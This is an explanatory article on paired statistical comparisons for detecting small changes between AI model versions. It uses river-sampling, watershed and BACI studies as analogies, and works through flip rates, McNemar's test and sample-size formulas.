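# Paired comparison designs for detecting small differences between AI model versions

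## What a paired comparison measures

In a paired comparison, evaluators give two versions of an AI model the same questions and analyse the difference between them on each question, instead of comparing their average scores. The method is much older than AI. Doctors use it to measure the same patients before and after a treatment, and river scientists use it to compare samples taken above and below a factory's outfall on the same day. It suits AI models because the difference between successive versions is often smaller than the variation in their test scores, but can still matter to a developer or a safety tester.

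Most of the models in question are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to prompts. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators usually give each answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect and report the average. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls a single question a test item and a single attempt at it a trial. Computer-scored evaluations are now common, but *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, says that consistent practices for making them valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

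From here on, a model version means one specific release, checkpoint (a copy saved during training), compressed copy or served configuration (the model together with the hardware, software and settings that run it for users). New versions appear quickly. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models without renaming them and that businesses fine-tune them (train them further on their own material) for jobs such as legal research or medical triage. Both alter the model's internal numbers and may change its behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to affect, so a model that passed its safety tests on the day of release may behave slightly differently a month later. Developers also try to run models more cheaply, for instance by storing those internal numbers at lower precision, and they need to know whether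 doing so reduces accuracy.

### Why two averages are weak evidence

Kaplan gives the example of a study reporting that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. Two runs of an unchanged model can also differ, and the reader needs to know by how much, which the two percentages don't show. If the study had reported no change, the reader would need to know how large a change it could have missed, and the percentages wouldn't show that either.

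Scores vary for two reasons. Data noise is variation due to which questions happened to be in the test. Anthropic's post *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes the questions as a draw from an unseen "question universe". People want to know how the model would do across that whole universe, but one draw may suit one model better than another. Prediction noise is variation due to a model answering the same question differently each time. Language models normally pick their words with some randomness. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) notes that even with that randomness switched off, the same model can answer differently on other hardware, or when the computer processes a request in a different batch, because small rounding errors accumulate.

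*evalci* (2026), a paper that presents software for comparing evaluation results, reports that on a test of a few thousand questions, a gap of 2 percentage points between two models is often within the noise from sample size alone. It also reports that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses two fictional models to show how easily averages mislead when reported alone. "Dreadnought" beats "Galleon" by 3.1 points on a programming test and by 2.7 points on a multilingual arithmetic test, but loses by 2.5 points on a mathematics test. When Miller analyzes the differences question by question, only Galleon's lead in mathematics, the smallest of the three, can be distinguished from noise. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, while the programming test has only 164. The arithmetic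 test has 2,500, but these are 250 problems in several languages each, so they carry less information than 2,500 independent questions would.

### Four days on an invented river

The figures in this example are invented. On four days somebody measures a pollutant upstream of a factory and again downstream of it.

| Day | Upstream | Downstream | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 16.2 | 1.2 |
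| 3 | 11 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 20 | 21.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | 13.5 | 14.55 | 1.05 |

The river is more than twice as dirty on the fourth day as on the first. Whatever causes the increase, perhaps rain or a farm upstream, affects both stations, and its effect is much larger than anything the factory adds.

How far to trust the average difference of 1.05 depends on its standard error, which is roughly how much the average would vary by chance if somebody repeated the exercise on four other days. If we treat the upstream and downstream averages as unrelated, as though the readings came from different weeks, the standard error is about 3.7, and a difference of 1.05 is too small to distinguish from chance. If we first subtract the readings day by day, the four differences are so alike that the standard error falls to about 0.06. The same readings then give an average difference about sixteen standard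 errors from zero.

The subtraction works because both stations are exposed to the same conditions on the same day. Grabow, Spooner and colleagues (1998), in a water-quality newsletter from North Carolina State University, therefore tell readers to put the upstream and downstream measurements for each date in the same spreadsheet row.

A careful sampler would also take a control sample, a second bottle from the upstream station. No factory lies between the two upstream bottles, so on average they should differ by about zero. This check can catch errors that the standard error misses. Suppose that the laboratory always analysed the second bottle of the day an hour late, and that the delay added 1 unit to the reading. The daily differences would vary no more than before, so the standard error would be just as small, and the sampler would wrongly attribute the extra unit to the factory. A second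 upstream bottle that waited the same hour would also read 1 unit too high, which would reveal the mistake.

### From the river to the model

In an evaluation, each question corresponds to a day, the old version to the upstream station, and the new version to the downstream station. The paired difference is the new version's score minus the old version's score on the same question. Hard questions correspond to dirty days. They lower both versions' scores, and the subtraction removes most of that effect. An unpaired comparison ignores which questions each version got right, so it leaves the effect in. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likens this to comparing one student's mark on this year's exam with another student's mark on last year's, when last year's questions may have been easier.

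A second run of the old version serves as the control sample. Comparing the two runs is a null comparison, one in which nothing meant to matter has changed. Kaplan likens it to checking that a laboratory scale gives the same reading when it weighs the same object twice. The scale also needs to be checked against a known weight, because a broken scale that always shows zero would pass the first check. Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), therefore includes versions whose damage a previous experiment had measured, to confirm that the method detects a loss when there is one.

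A river can't be measured again as it was last Tuesday, but a model can answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of its previous attempts. Wang remarks that people cannot forget their earlier thoughts in this way, and that doctors cannot undo a treatment to try it afresh. An evaluator can therefore reduce prediction noise directly by averaging several answers to each question. Averaging does not reduce data noise, because it adds no new questions.

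The river example also makes pairing look more effective than it usually is for comparing models. Its two columns of readings rise and fall almost together, which is why pairing cuts the standard error nearly sixtyfold. Two models' scores on the same questions are much less closely related. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for the question scores of leading models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If two models' scores are equally spread out, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error by a little under a third. That is far less than in the river example, but still worth having because it takes no extra work. Two versions of the same model should have more closely correlated scores than two unrelated models, and Wang expects larger gains for similar pairs.

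### False alarms, missed changes and flips

A statistical test's false-positive rate is how often it indicates a difference when there is none. Most researchers set it at 5%, a convention that Kübler and colleagues follow while conceding that the number has no deeper meaning. At that rate, a team that runs twenty separate tests on an unchanged model should expect about one false positive.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power. From here on, this means 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate unless stated otherwise. Miller gives an example with invented but plausible inputs, in which two models' scores correlate at 0.5 and there is no prediction noise. The test then needs about 969 questions to detect a true difference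 of 3 points. A test of 200 questions would probably miss a 3-point loss, so finding no significant difference with that test is only weak evidence that no such loss occurred.

The minimum detectable difference is larger than the observed gap needed for a significant result. Wang gives the gaps needed for significance on HumanEval, the programming test with 164 questions, for a model that solves about half of them. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. With pairing alone, the test would miss a true difference of exactly 8 points about half the time, because chance would push the observed gap below the threshold. Detecting a difference four times out of five requires a true difference about 1.4 times the threshold, or roughly 11 points with pairing alone.

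When answers are either right or wrong, the paired difference on a question is −1, 0 or +1. A flip is a question that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and the flip rate is the share of test questions that are flips. A negative flip is a question that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong.

The same difference in average scores can come from very different numbers of flips. Suppose the new version scores 2 points lower than the old one on a test of 1,000 questions. Perhaps 40 questions flipped, 30 of them negatively and 10 positively, or perhaps 400 flipped, 210 negatively and 190 positively. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Forty tosses give 30 or more heads about once in a thousand tries, so the first result is strong evidence of a decline. Four hundred tosses give 210 or more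 heads about once in six tries, so the second is hardly any evidence. Kübler and colleagues base their test only on the questions where the versions disagree, because the others don't show the direction of the change.

### Changed, worse, and because of the version

Evidence about two versions has to answer three separate questions, and a good answer to one can easily pass for an answer to another.

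A model's average score can stay the same even when its behaviour changes. If 50 questions flip in the negative direction and 50 in the other, the score is unchanged, but the model behaves differently on 100 questions. A raw count of flips is not enough to show change either, because some flips occur even when nobody has altered the model. Kübler and colleagues criticise earlier work on compressed models for treating flips as a sign of damage without allowing for this. The null comparison provides the baseline. If the old version disagrees with itself on 6% of questions, a flip rate of 6% between versions is no sign of change. Failing to find a difference does not show that nothing changed, since a small enough test will miss almost any difference. To show that, the evaluator has to name an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still be too small to matter, and then show that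 all plausible values of the difference lie inside it. In the earlier of Kaplan's two papers, the margin is 0.3 points on the rating scale, and a modified model counts as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval (the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well) falls between −0.3 and +0.3.

Accuracy has fallen only if more than half of the flips are negative. The scoring rule determines which flips count as negative. If the rule marks an overcautious refusal as correct, a version that refuses more often will appear to improve.

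A small standard error does not show that the change of version caused the difference. If a drain entered the invented river between the two stations, the figures would be just as precise, but the factory might not be the cause. *Study design type*, Australian government guidance on water monitoring, warns that differences between a control site upstream and the sites below a disturbance "may not be due solely to the disturbance itself". In evaluations, a model may run in a degraded state. The International Network lists several possible reasons, including software bugs, wrongly configured prompt templates and changes on the provider's side, and cautions that average scores may not reveal them. Many evaluations also use a second AI model to judge the answers. Kaplan argues that a biased judge can still measure change, because its biases cancel in the subtraction if they are the same before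 and after. That is a validity condition, something that must hold for a measured difference to be due to the change of version. If the provider updates the judge between the two runs, the condition fails, and asking more questions will make the estimate more precise without removing the effect of the update.

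## What river and watershed studies show about control stations

*Rethinking Paired-Catchment Studies*, by Wondzell, Johnson and colleagues, dates the first use of a reference catchment to a 1910 study at Wagon Wheel Gap in Colorado. A reference catchment is an area that researchers leave untreated and compare with treated land, so that they can see the effects of weather alone. Since 1910, hydrologists and ecologists have argued at length about what a control station does and does not remove from a comparison. They mostly use three designs.

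### What each design subtracts

The invented river example uses upstream-downstream sampling, with paired readings from above and below the factory. Grabow, Spooner and colleagues (1999) point out in a later issue of their newsletter that if the water takes a long time to travel between the stations, the sampler may need to delay the downstream sample by the travel time. Subtracting the upstream reading from the downstream one removes whatever arrives from further up the river, but leaves in anything that joins it between the stations, such as water from a drain or a natural spring.

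A paired-watershed study uses two separate areas of land, each draining to its own stream, and two periods. During the first, called the calibration period, farmers manage both areas as usual while researchers measure both streams and fit a line that predicts one stream's readings from the other's. This period typically lasts at least two years. The farmers then change their practice in one watershed only, for example by applying fertilizer more precisely, and the researchers keep measuring for another two years or more. The researchers use the calibration line and new readings from the untreated stream, the control, to predict what the treated stream's readings would have been without the change. They estimate the effect by subtracting this prediction from the observed readings. This removes the effect of weather shared by both areas and any lasting difference between them, because the line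 doesn't require the two streams to be equal. Researchers can analyse an upstream-downstream study in the same way if they have data from before and after the change.

The before-after-control-impact design, or BACI, tests whether the difference between two sites changes after an event. Its best-known form comes from *Environmental Impact Assessment* (Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker, 1986), a reply to the ecologist Hurlbert, who had argued that many samples from one control site and one impact site show only that the sites differ, which they might have done without the event. In this design, researchers sample both sites at nearly the same time, on many dates both before and after the event. For each date, they subtract the control reading from the impact reading, then compare the average difference before the event with the average after it.

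BACI therefore subtracts twice, first to remove the conditions both sites share on the day, and then to remove the gap that already existed between them. In the invented river example, readings at the downstream station averaged 1.05 units higher. If the gap had been 0.4 before the factory opened, the factory's contribution would be 0.65, and the upstream-downstream comparison alone would have overstated it by more than half.

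The method assumes that, without the event, the gap would not depend on how dirty the river is that day, but it often does. A site that always carries 10% more sediment than its control will show a larger gap after a storm than in a dry week. Researchers therefore often take logarithms of the measurements first, which turns a constant ratio into a constant difference.

### A detection limit, worked through

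The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells monitoring projects to work out in advance how large a change they could detect. Harcum and Dressing (2015), in *Minimum Detectable Change and Power Analysis*, a memorandum for the agency, give an example with 52 samples before a change in land management and 52 after it. The average concentration beforehand is 36.9 milligrams per litre, and the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single sample from the average, is 21.2. The smallest detectable drop is

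(1.66 + 0.85) × 21.2 × √(1/52 + 1/52) = 10.4 milligrams per litre,

or 28% of the starting level. The 1.66 sets the false-positive rate at 5% and the 0.85 sets the power at 80%. The rest is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. This test looks only for a decrease. One that also looked for increases would need a change of about 32%.

EPA's earlier guidance, *Minimum Detectable Change Analysis*, leaves out the 0.85. It gives 6.9 milligrams per litre, or 19%, for the same samples, but at a power of 50%.

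The limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many. The split between the periods before and after the change also matters, because extra samples afterwards only partly make up for a short baseline. Harcum and Dressing put the limit at 42% with 24 samples in each period. Collecting 104 samples afterwards instead of 24 lowers it to 33%, but taking 52 in each period lowers it to 28% with 24 fewer samples in total.

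Samples collected close together in time also provide less information than the same number of independent samples, because river conditions are similar from one day to the next. If successive readings correlate at 0.5, EPA's correction multiplies the standard error by about 1.7, which raises the 28% to 49%.

The worked example has no control station. If the sampler adds one and uses a fitted line to remove the part of each reading that the control predicts, a correlation of *r* between the stations leaves √(1 − *r*²) of the original spread. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit falls only from 28% to 27%. At 0.6 it falls to 23%, and at 0.9 to 12%. This fits the rule of thumb that Harcum and Dressing take from an earlier numerical study, that correlations below 0.3 don't help and correlations above 0.6 can help a lot.

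Subtracting the control station's readings is riskier than using a fitted line. If the two stations vary equally, subtraction reduces the spread only when their correlation is above 0.5. Below that, a before-after comparison would be more precise without the control, though it would not account for a change in the weather. The fitted line avoids most of this loss of precision because it gives a weakly related control little weight. But it works best when conditions at the control station are similar in both periods. In EPA's formula, the standard error grows if, for example, the years before the change were wet and the years after it were dry.

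### Two pairs of watersheds in Ohio

King, Smiley and colleagues (2008), in *Validation of paired watersheds for assessing conservation practices*, checked whether their control watersheds were good enough before anyone applied the planned treatment. They studied two pairs of small watersheds within the Upper Big Walnut Creek watershed in Ohio. One pair had channelized streams, deepened and straightened to drain fields faster, while the other had streams that still followed their natural course.

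In 2005 and 2006 the team measured water volume, eight chemical loads (sediment, four measures of nitrogen and phosphorus, and three herbicides) and five features of the fish community, such as the number of species. Most correlations between paired watersheds were above 0.6. For water volume outside the growing season, they were above 0.9 in both pairs, probably because harvested fields are much alike, whereas in summer one watershed may be planted with corn and the other with soybeans.

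The table gives the smallest detectable change in each water measurement, based on all 24 months of data. The changes are percentages of the control watershed's average, so they can exceed 100%.

| Measurement | Channelized pair | Unchannelized pair |
|---|---|---|
| Water volume | 17% | 17% |
| Suspended sediment | 30% | 204% |
| Nitrate | 8% | 36% |
| Total nitrogen | 10% | 33% |
| Dissolved phosphorus | 21% | 91% |
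| Total phosphorus | 31% | 95% |
| Metolachlor (herbicide) | 6% | 58% |
| Simazine (herbicide) | 80% | 69% |
| Atrazine (herbicide) | 6% | 66% |

These limits don't allow for statistical power either. For 80% power, they would be about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 11% and 51% for nitrate.

The unchannelized pair had worse detection limits than the channelized pair but stronger correlations. Of the 16 seasonal correlations for sediment, nutrients and herbicides, 13 were above 0.6 in the unchannelized pair, compared with 10 in the channelized pair. For sediment outside the growing season, for example, the control explained 91% of the variation in the treated watershed's load, but that load rose about five times as fast as the control's, and the remaining 9% was still large compared with the control's average. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee a low detection limit, because the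 limit depends on the absolute amount of unexplained variation, not its share of the total.

Some of the low limits are also suspect. Atrazine in the channelized pair has a limit of 6%, even though the two watersheds' loads were almost unrelated. More than three-quarters of the treated watershed had joined a programme to reduce atrazine use, so little of it reached the stream, and such small loads could not vary much. Six percent of the control's average load could be a large part of the treated watershed's remaining load. The team also calculates limits below 1% for several fish measures, which seem implausibly low for six sampling rounds, especially as the correlation for one of them was 0.02.

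According to the paper's abstract, the design can quantify the effects of conservation practices. The closing discussion describes the chance of detecting a significant change as "somewhat small except for a small subset of response variables", which is more cautious and, I think, closer to the numbers.

### Clearer water at Morro Bay

A study near Morro Bay, California, did detect a change, and Grabow and colleagues use it to teach paired-watershed analysis. Chumash Creek received new land-management practices, and nearby Walters Creek served as the control. Instruments recorded turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, every half hour.

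The analysts averaged thousands of readings into 35 values, one per storm. Successive half-hourly readings at Chumash Creek correlated at about 0.75, so counting each one as separate evidence would have made the result look far more certain than it was. They took logarithms of the averages and fitted one line for the storms before July 1996 and another for those after. At the control creek's average turbidity, the first line predicts about 755 turbidity units at Chumash Creek and the second about 387, a reduction of 49%. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

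The reduction may vary widely around that average, though. The two lines imply a reduction of nearly 80% at 100 units in the control creek, but only about 5% at 1,000. The evidence that the slopes differ is weaker (a p-value of 0.076, above the usual 0.05 cutoff), so this pattern could be chance. If it is real, the new practices had the least effect in the muddiest storms, which may matter most. The calibration line also rests on only 12 storms, so a few unusual ones could have changed its slope.

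### One dam, nine years, several conclusions

In *Cautions on using the Before-After-Control-Impact design in environmental effects monitoring programs*, Smokorowski and Randall used an unusually long record from the Magpie River in Ontario. Until 2004, rules limited how quickly a hydroelectric dam on the river could raise or lower its flow. From 2005 the operator could change it as fast as it liked. They had three years of data from before the change and six from after it, with the undammed Batchawana River as the control. They asked what they would have concluded if they had stopped early, skipped years or had only half the design.

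Using only data from the first three years after the change, the test on differences showed no significant effect on the total weight of fish caught per unit of area. With only the last three years, it showed a decline in both fast and slow water. With all six years, the decline was no longer significant after the researchers tightened the threshold to account for the number of tests they ran. For invertebrate diversity, the test showed a strong effect in the first three years and none in the last three.

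Sampling every other year was worse still. Data from 2005, 2007 and 2009 showed a significant effect on invertebrate abundance, but data from 2006, 2008 and 2010 did not. Invertebrates in the Magpie happened to do well in the even years.

A real delay may explain part of this. The small fish in the samples live for three to five years, so a change in breeding or survival would take about that long to show up fully. An early null result for fish could then be correct at the time but misleading about later years. A delay is a harder explanation to apply to the alternating invertebrate results, and the researchers suspect that something other than the dam was involved.

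Both incomplete designs gave misleading results. Without the control river, the before-after data from the Magpie showed no significant change in any measure. Without data from before the dam's rules changed, the Magpie appeared to have lost fish diversity, because it had less than the Batchawana. But it had less before the change too, and the full BACI analysis found no effect on fish diversity for any combination of years.

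Smokorowski and Randall describe their results as robust to the choice of statistical model. That description seems generous, because the test on differences found effects on fish weight and invertebrate abundance that the more common analysis of variance did not find in the same years of data. They still regard a well-designed BACI study as one of the best options, and recommend at least three years of data beforehand and unbroken blocks of years afterwards.

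### When the control fails

All three designs depend on four validity conditions.

The treatment must not reach the control. In Ohio, the atrazine programme covered the whole Upper Big Walnut Creek area, and some farmers in the channelized pair's control watershed, fewer than a quarter, joined it. A control that receives some of the treatment changes in the same direction as the treated site, so subtracting the control removes part of the treatment effect along with the effect of the weather.

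The comparison requires that nothing else affect only one station. Data from before the event account for an old drain or spring between the stations, because its contribution is already part of the earlier gap, but they can't account for a new drain that opens in the same month as the factory.

The relation between the sites must also be stable, which is hard to verify with one control. King and colleagues found that the gap in water volume was already drifting in both of their pairs before the planned treatment began, upwards in one and downwards in the other. They suspected that the trends would disappear in a longer record. But the much longer record at the H. J. Andrews Experimental Forest in Oregon also gives reason for doubt. Researchers there calibrated pairs of catchments for 6 to 10 years, then relied on those calibrations for more than half a century of studies on logging. Wondzell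 and colleagues report that during that time floods wore down or destroyed gauges, vandals damaged some, and instruments and staff changed. Any of these could shift one stream's readings relative to the other's, and the shift would appear in the analysis as an effect of logging.

To find out how much this matters, they compared untreated catchments with one another as if one of each pair had been logged (a null comparison). They drew the calibration years at random, repeated the exercise hundreds of thousands of times, and required a real effect to fall outside the range that held 95% of the false effects. The untreated streams had diverged enough to limit what anyone could conclude about logging, especially in late summer, when the streams are very low.

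Ecologists have disagreed for decades about whether a study needs more than one control. Underwood argued in 1991 that it does, because with a single pair, any divergence between the sites looks like an impact. Stewart-Oaten and Bence replied in 2001 that researchers choose a control for how closely it follows the impact site, so the variation among other possible controls doesn't matter. They have a good case when the goal is to reduce noise. But researchers with only one control cannot tell whether it has drifted, and the Oregon results suggest that over long periods the drift can be as large as the effects they are looking for.

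Finally, both samples have to reflect the same conditions, so researchers try to collect them at the same time. The Ontario team caught fish in the Batchawana each July and in the Magpie each August. As long as the month's delay has the same effect every year, that effect becomes part of the constant difference between the rivers and cancels out. The effects of an early summer in one year or a flood between the two visits would not cancel out.

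### Near or far

A nearby control usually shares more of the treated site's weather, soil and farming, so its readings correlate better with the treated site's. It is also more likely to receive some of the treatment, because neighbouring farmers copy each other and fish swim between sites. A distant control avoids this, but a storm may hit one site and miss the other.

The Batchawana is roughly 110 kilometres from the Magpie, well out of reach of the dam, yet the yearly flows of the two rivers correlated at nearly 0.8. A control like that leaves about twice as much unexplained variation as a neighbour that correlates at 0.95, so reaching the same detection limit would take about four times as many samples. Extra samples can make up for the weaker correlation, but if a fifth of the treatment's effect leaks into a nearby control, the estimate will be a fifth too small however many samples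 are taken. When leakage is a serious possibility, it is usually safer to use the more distant control, or to use both a near and a distant one, since a leak should show up as a gap between the two.

### Checking the laboratory

EPA's calculation assumes that errors from sampling, transport and the laboratory are negligible compared with the river's own variation. A control station doesn't test this assumption, because its samples go through the same process.

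To make a split sample, the sampler divides one bottle in two and has each half analysed separately, without telling the laboratory that they belong together. Any difference between the halves comes from handling and analysis. A second bottle from the same station would also reflect small variations in the river water itself.

A blank is a bottle of pure water that goes through the same steps as the real samples. If the laboratory finds pollutant in it, the process is adding some. If the process added the same amount at every station, the addition would cancel when the stations were compared, but contamination from dirty equipment at one station would not. Chemists also add a known amount of pollutant to a sample, called a spike, to check how much of it the laboratory finds. A method that recovered only 80% of the pollutant would shrink every reading, and the difference between stations,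 by a fifth.

King and colleagues found no herbicide in their blanks and recovered 95% to 105% of what they had added to their spikes. But they made the spikes with ultrapure water, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method recovers herbicide from a muddy stream.

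## The statistics of a paired difference

A control station helps only to the extent that its readings move with those of the treated site, and the same is true of the old version of a model. We can calculate how much the old version helps on, for example, a test of 1,000 questions where the two versions each get about half the answers right and disagree on 10%. Kübler and colleagues give these figures as typical for a compressed model and its original.

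### Where the saving comes from

Let A be the new version's score on a randomly chosen question and B the old version's score on the same question. The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its own average. If *a* and *b* are the distances of A and B from their averages, the paired difference lies *a* − *b* from its average, and

(*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*.

Averaging each term over all possible questions gives

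Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

where Cov(A, B), the covariance, is the average of *ab*. Dividing by the number of questions, N, gives the variance of the average difference, and the square root of that is its standard error. An unpaired comparison uses the same formula without the last term.

The covariance is positive when both versions tend to do well on the same questions, which happens when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each version gets 95% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones right. Each scores 50% overall. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 25% of the questions. Instead, both are right on about 45%, nearly all of them easy. The covariance is the difference between these two figures, about 0.20.

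A right-or-wrong score with average *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50%. The variance of an unpaired difference between two such scores is therefore 0.50, and the standard error over 1,000 questions is √(0.50/1,000), or 2.24 points. Pairing subtracts twice the covariance, 2 × 0.20, which leaves a variance of 0.10 and a standard error of 1.00 point. An unpaired comparison would need 5,000 questions to be as precise.

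All the remaining variance in this example is prediction noise, since the two versions have the same chance of success on every question. Miller shows that pairing can't remove this noise, because the random part of one version's answer is unrelated to the random part of the other's.

An evaluator who has only two published averages cannot calculate the covariance and must use the unpaired formula. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes both calculations for inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 evaluations created with the UK AI Security Institute. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who wrote the paper, consider the paired calculation essential for reliable comparisons.

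### Only the flips count

Suppose the 1,000 questions come out like this:

| | New version correct | New version incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 450 | 60 |
| Old version incorrect | 40 | 450 |

The old version gets 510 right and the new one 490, so the difference is −2.0 points. The 900 questions on which they agree each contribute zero, so the whole gap comes from the 60 negative flips and the 40 positive ones.

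The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for tables like this in 1947. It squares the difference between the counts of the two kinds of flip and divides by their total, which here gives (60 − 40)²/100 = 4. If the versions were equally good, a value of 4 or more would arise approximately 4.6% of the time. The exact version of the test treats the flips as 100 fair coin tosses and gives a 5.7% chance of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40. In an unpaired test on the same data, the gap would be only 0.9 standard errors, which is not unusual.

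The two versions of McNemar's test give p-values on either side of 5% here, and this sometimes happens with real data. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) describes two models that differ by 0.46 percentage points on HellaSwag, a common-sense test of 10,042 questions. The flips split 295 to 249, which gives a p-value of 4.9% on the approximate test and 5.4% on the exact test. It would be unwise to let a decision depend on which version the software happens to run.

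Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test, which tests only for losses, because they want to know whether a cheaper version is worse. It gives a p-value of 2.8% for the 60–40 split, half the two-sided figure. The one-sided test is more sensitive, and using it is legitimate if the evaluator chose the direction beforehand. Someone who sees a loss and then decides to test only for losses doubles the false-positive rate.

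The flips also determine the standard error. The square of a paired difference is 1 on a flip and 0 everywhere else, so the average square is the flip rate, *f*. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

Var(A − B) = *f* − *d*²,

where *d* is the true difference. With no true difference, the variance of the average difference is simply *f*/N. For 10% flips and 1,000 questions, this again gives a standard error of 1.00 point. The correction *d*² hardly matters for small differences: at 2 points it is 0.0004. The unpaired formula, with its variance of 0.50, amounts to assuming that the versions flip on half of all questions, as two people tossing coins would.

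Kübler and colleagues conclude from this that questions both versions always get right, or always get wrong, cost money to run and add nothing to the statistical test. If the evaluator can predict and drop these questions, the difference and the flip rate both rise, and the power stays the same. But accuracy on the remaining questions no longer describes performance on the original set, so a team that also wants to publish a score still needs the full set.

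### From standard error to sample size

To be significant at the 5% level, an observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To exceed that threshold four times out of five, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(*f*/N),

or 2.8 points in the running example. The unpaired figure is 6.3 points. With 12,000 questions, about the size of the exam-style test MMLU-Pro, they fall to 0.8 and 1.8 points.

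Turning the formula round gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference *d*:

N = 7.85 × *f*/*d*²,

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84 before rounding. (For larger differences, *f* − *d*² replaces *f*.) The results depend heavily on the flip rate:

| Flip rate | Detectable with 1,000 questions | Detectable with 12,000 questions | Questions needed to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
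| 2% | 1.3 points | 0.4 points | 1,600 |
| 10% | 2.8 points | 0.8 points | 7,800 |
| 30% | 4.9 points | 1.4 points | 23,500 |
| Unpaired, 50% accuracy | 6.3 points | 1.8 points | 39,200 |

Choosing the number of questions for a test therefore requires an estimate of the flip rate. Kübler and colleagues consider a developer who wants a 95% chance of detecting a 0.2-point drop, and point out that there is no general answer to how many questions this takes. With their one-sided test, the developer would need about 54,000 questions at a flip rate of 2% and 271,000 at 10%.

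*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests three ways to guess the agreement rate, which is 1 minus the flip rate. The best is to run both models on a separate set of similar questions. Among models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the agreement rates on the practice questions and on the final test correlated at 0.99. An evaluator who can't run the models beforehand can fit a line to past results or, if there are none, assume a middling value.

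Past results predicted agreement much better than they predicted the size of improvements. On GLUE, a group of language tests, Card and colleagues' fitted line explained 97% of the variation in agreement rates but only 69% of the variation in accuracy gains. Planners can work with this because the formula doesn't require a forecast of *d*, so the evaluator can instead enter the smallest loss that would matter. For two versions of one model, the rate at which the old version's answers flip between repeated runs gives a rough floor for *f*.

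Card and colleagues also warn against calculating power after a test from the observed difference. When a small test gives a significant result, the observed difference is usually an overestimate. If the new version in the running example is truly 1 point worse, the test has about a 17% chance of reaching significance. When it does, the observed difference is at least 1.96 points, roughly double the true difference.

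### A check case and a disputed formula

Kotawala works through a case that anyone can use to check their software. One model gets 65% right and the other 60%, and their question scores correlate at 0.30. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, so

Var(A − B) = 0.2275 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.30 × √(0.2275 × 0.24) = 0.327.

Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.05² gives 1,028 questions when the inputs are not rounded. A correlation of 0.30 at these accuracies means a flip rate of 33%, which is high for two versions of one model. At a flip rate of 10%, detecting the same 5-point difference would take about 306 questions.

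Kotawala warns about an error that starts with a calculator for unpaired comparisons. For these accuracies, some formulas return 736 questions. Multiplying by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gives 515, almost exactly half the right answer. The adjustment is sound, but 736 allows for the variance of only one score, and a difference contains two. An unpaired comparison needs about 1,470 questions for each model, and 70% of that is close to 1,028. A team that used 515 questions would detect a true 5-point difference only about half the time. Calculators differ on whether their output already includes both variances, so running the check case is safer than trusting the label.

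Miller's sample-size formula is more general, because it allows for several answers to each question:

N = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K*_A + *σ*²_B/*K*_B)/*d*².

Here *ω*² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. Each *σ*² is one model's prediction noise, and each *K* is the number of answers the evaluator averages.

This formula assumes a paired analysis, as Miller writes in the section on power, and the definition of *ω*² includes the −2Cov term. Kotawala mistakenly describes it as a formula for unpaired comparisons. Miller's unpaired formula appears earlier in the paper, as a standard error for comparing two reported averages. With one answer per question, Miller's and Kotawala's formulas give the same number. Kotawala reports that across 40 pairs of results, the unpaired calculation needs a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the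 paired one. That ratio is a fair measure of what pairing saved on those data, but it isn't an improvement on Miller's formula.

The example in which Miller arrives at 969 questions contains an error, though it doesn't affect the formula. The example's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/12. With a correlation of 0.5, the identity gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, but Miller has 1/9. With the correct variance, the test would need about 727 questions.

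### Questions that come in groups

These calculations treat each question as independent evidence. But many tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds in the covariances between questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for one Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the increase was from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

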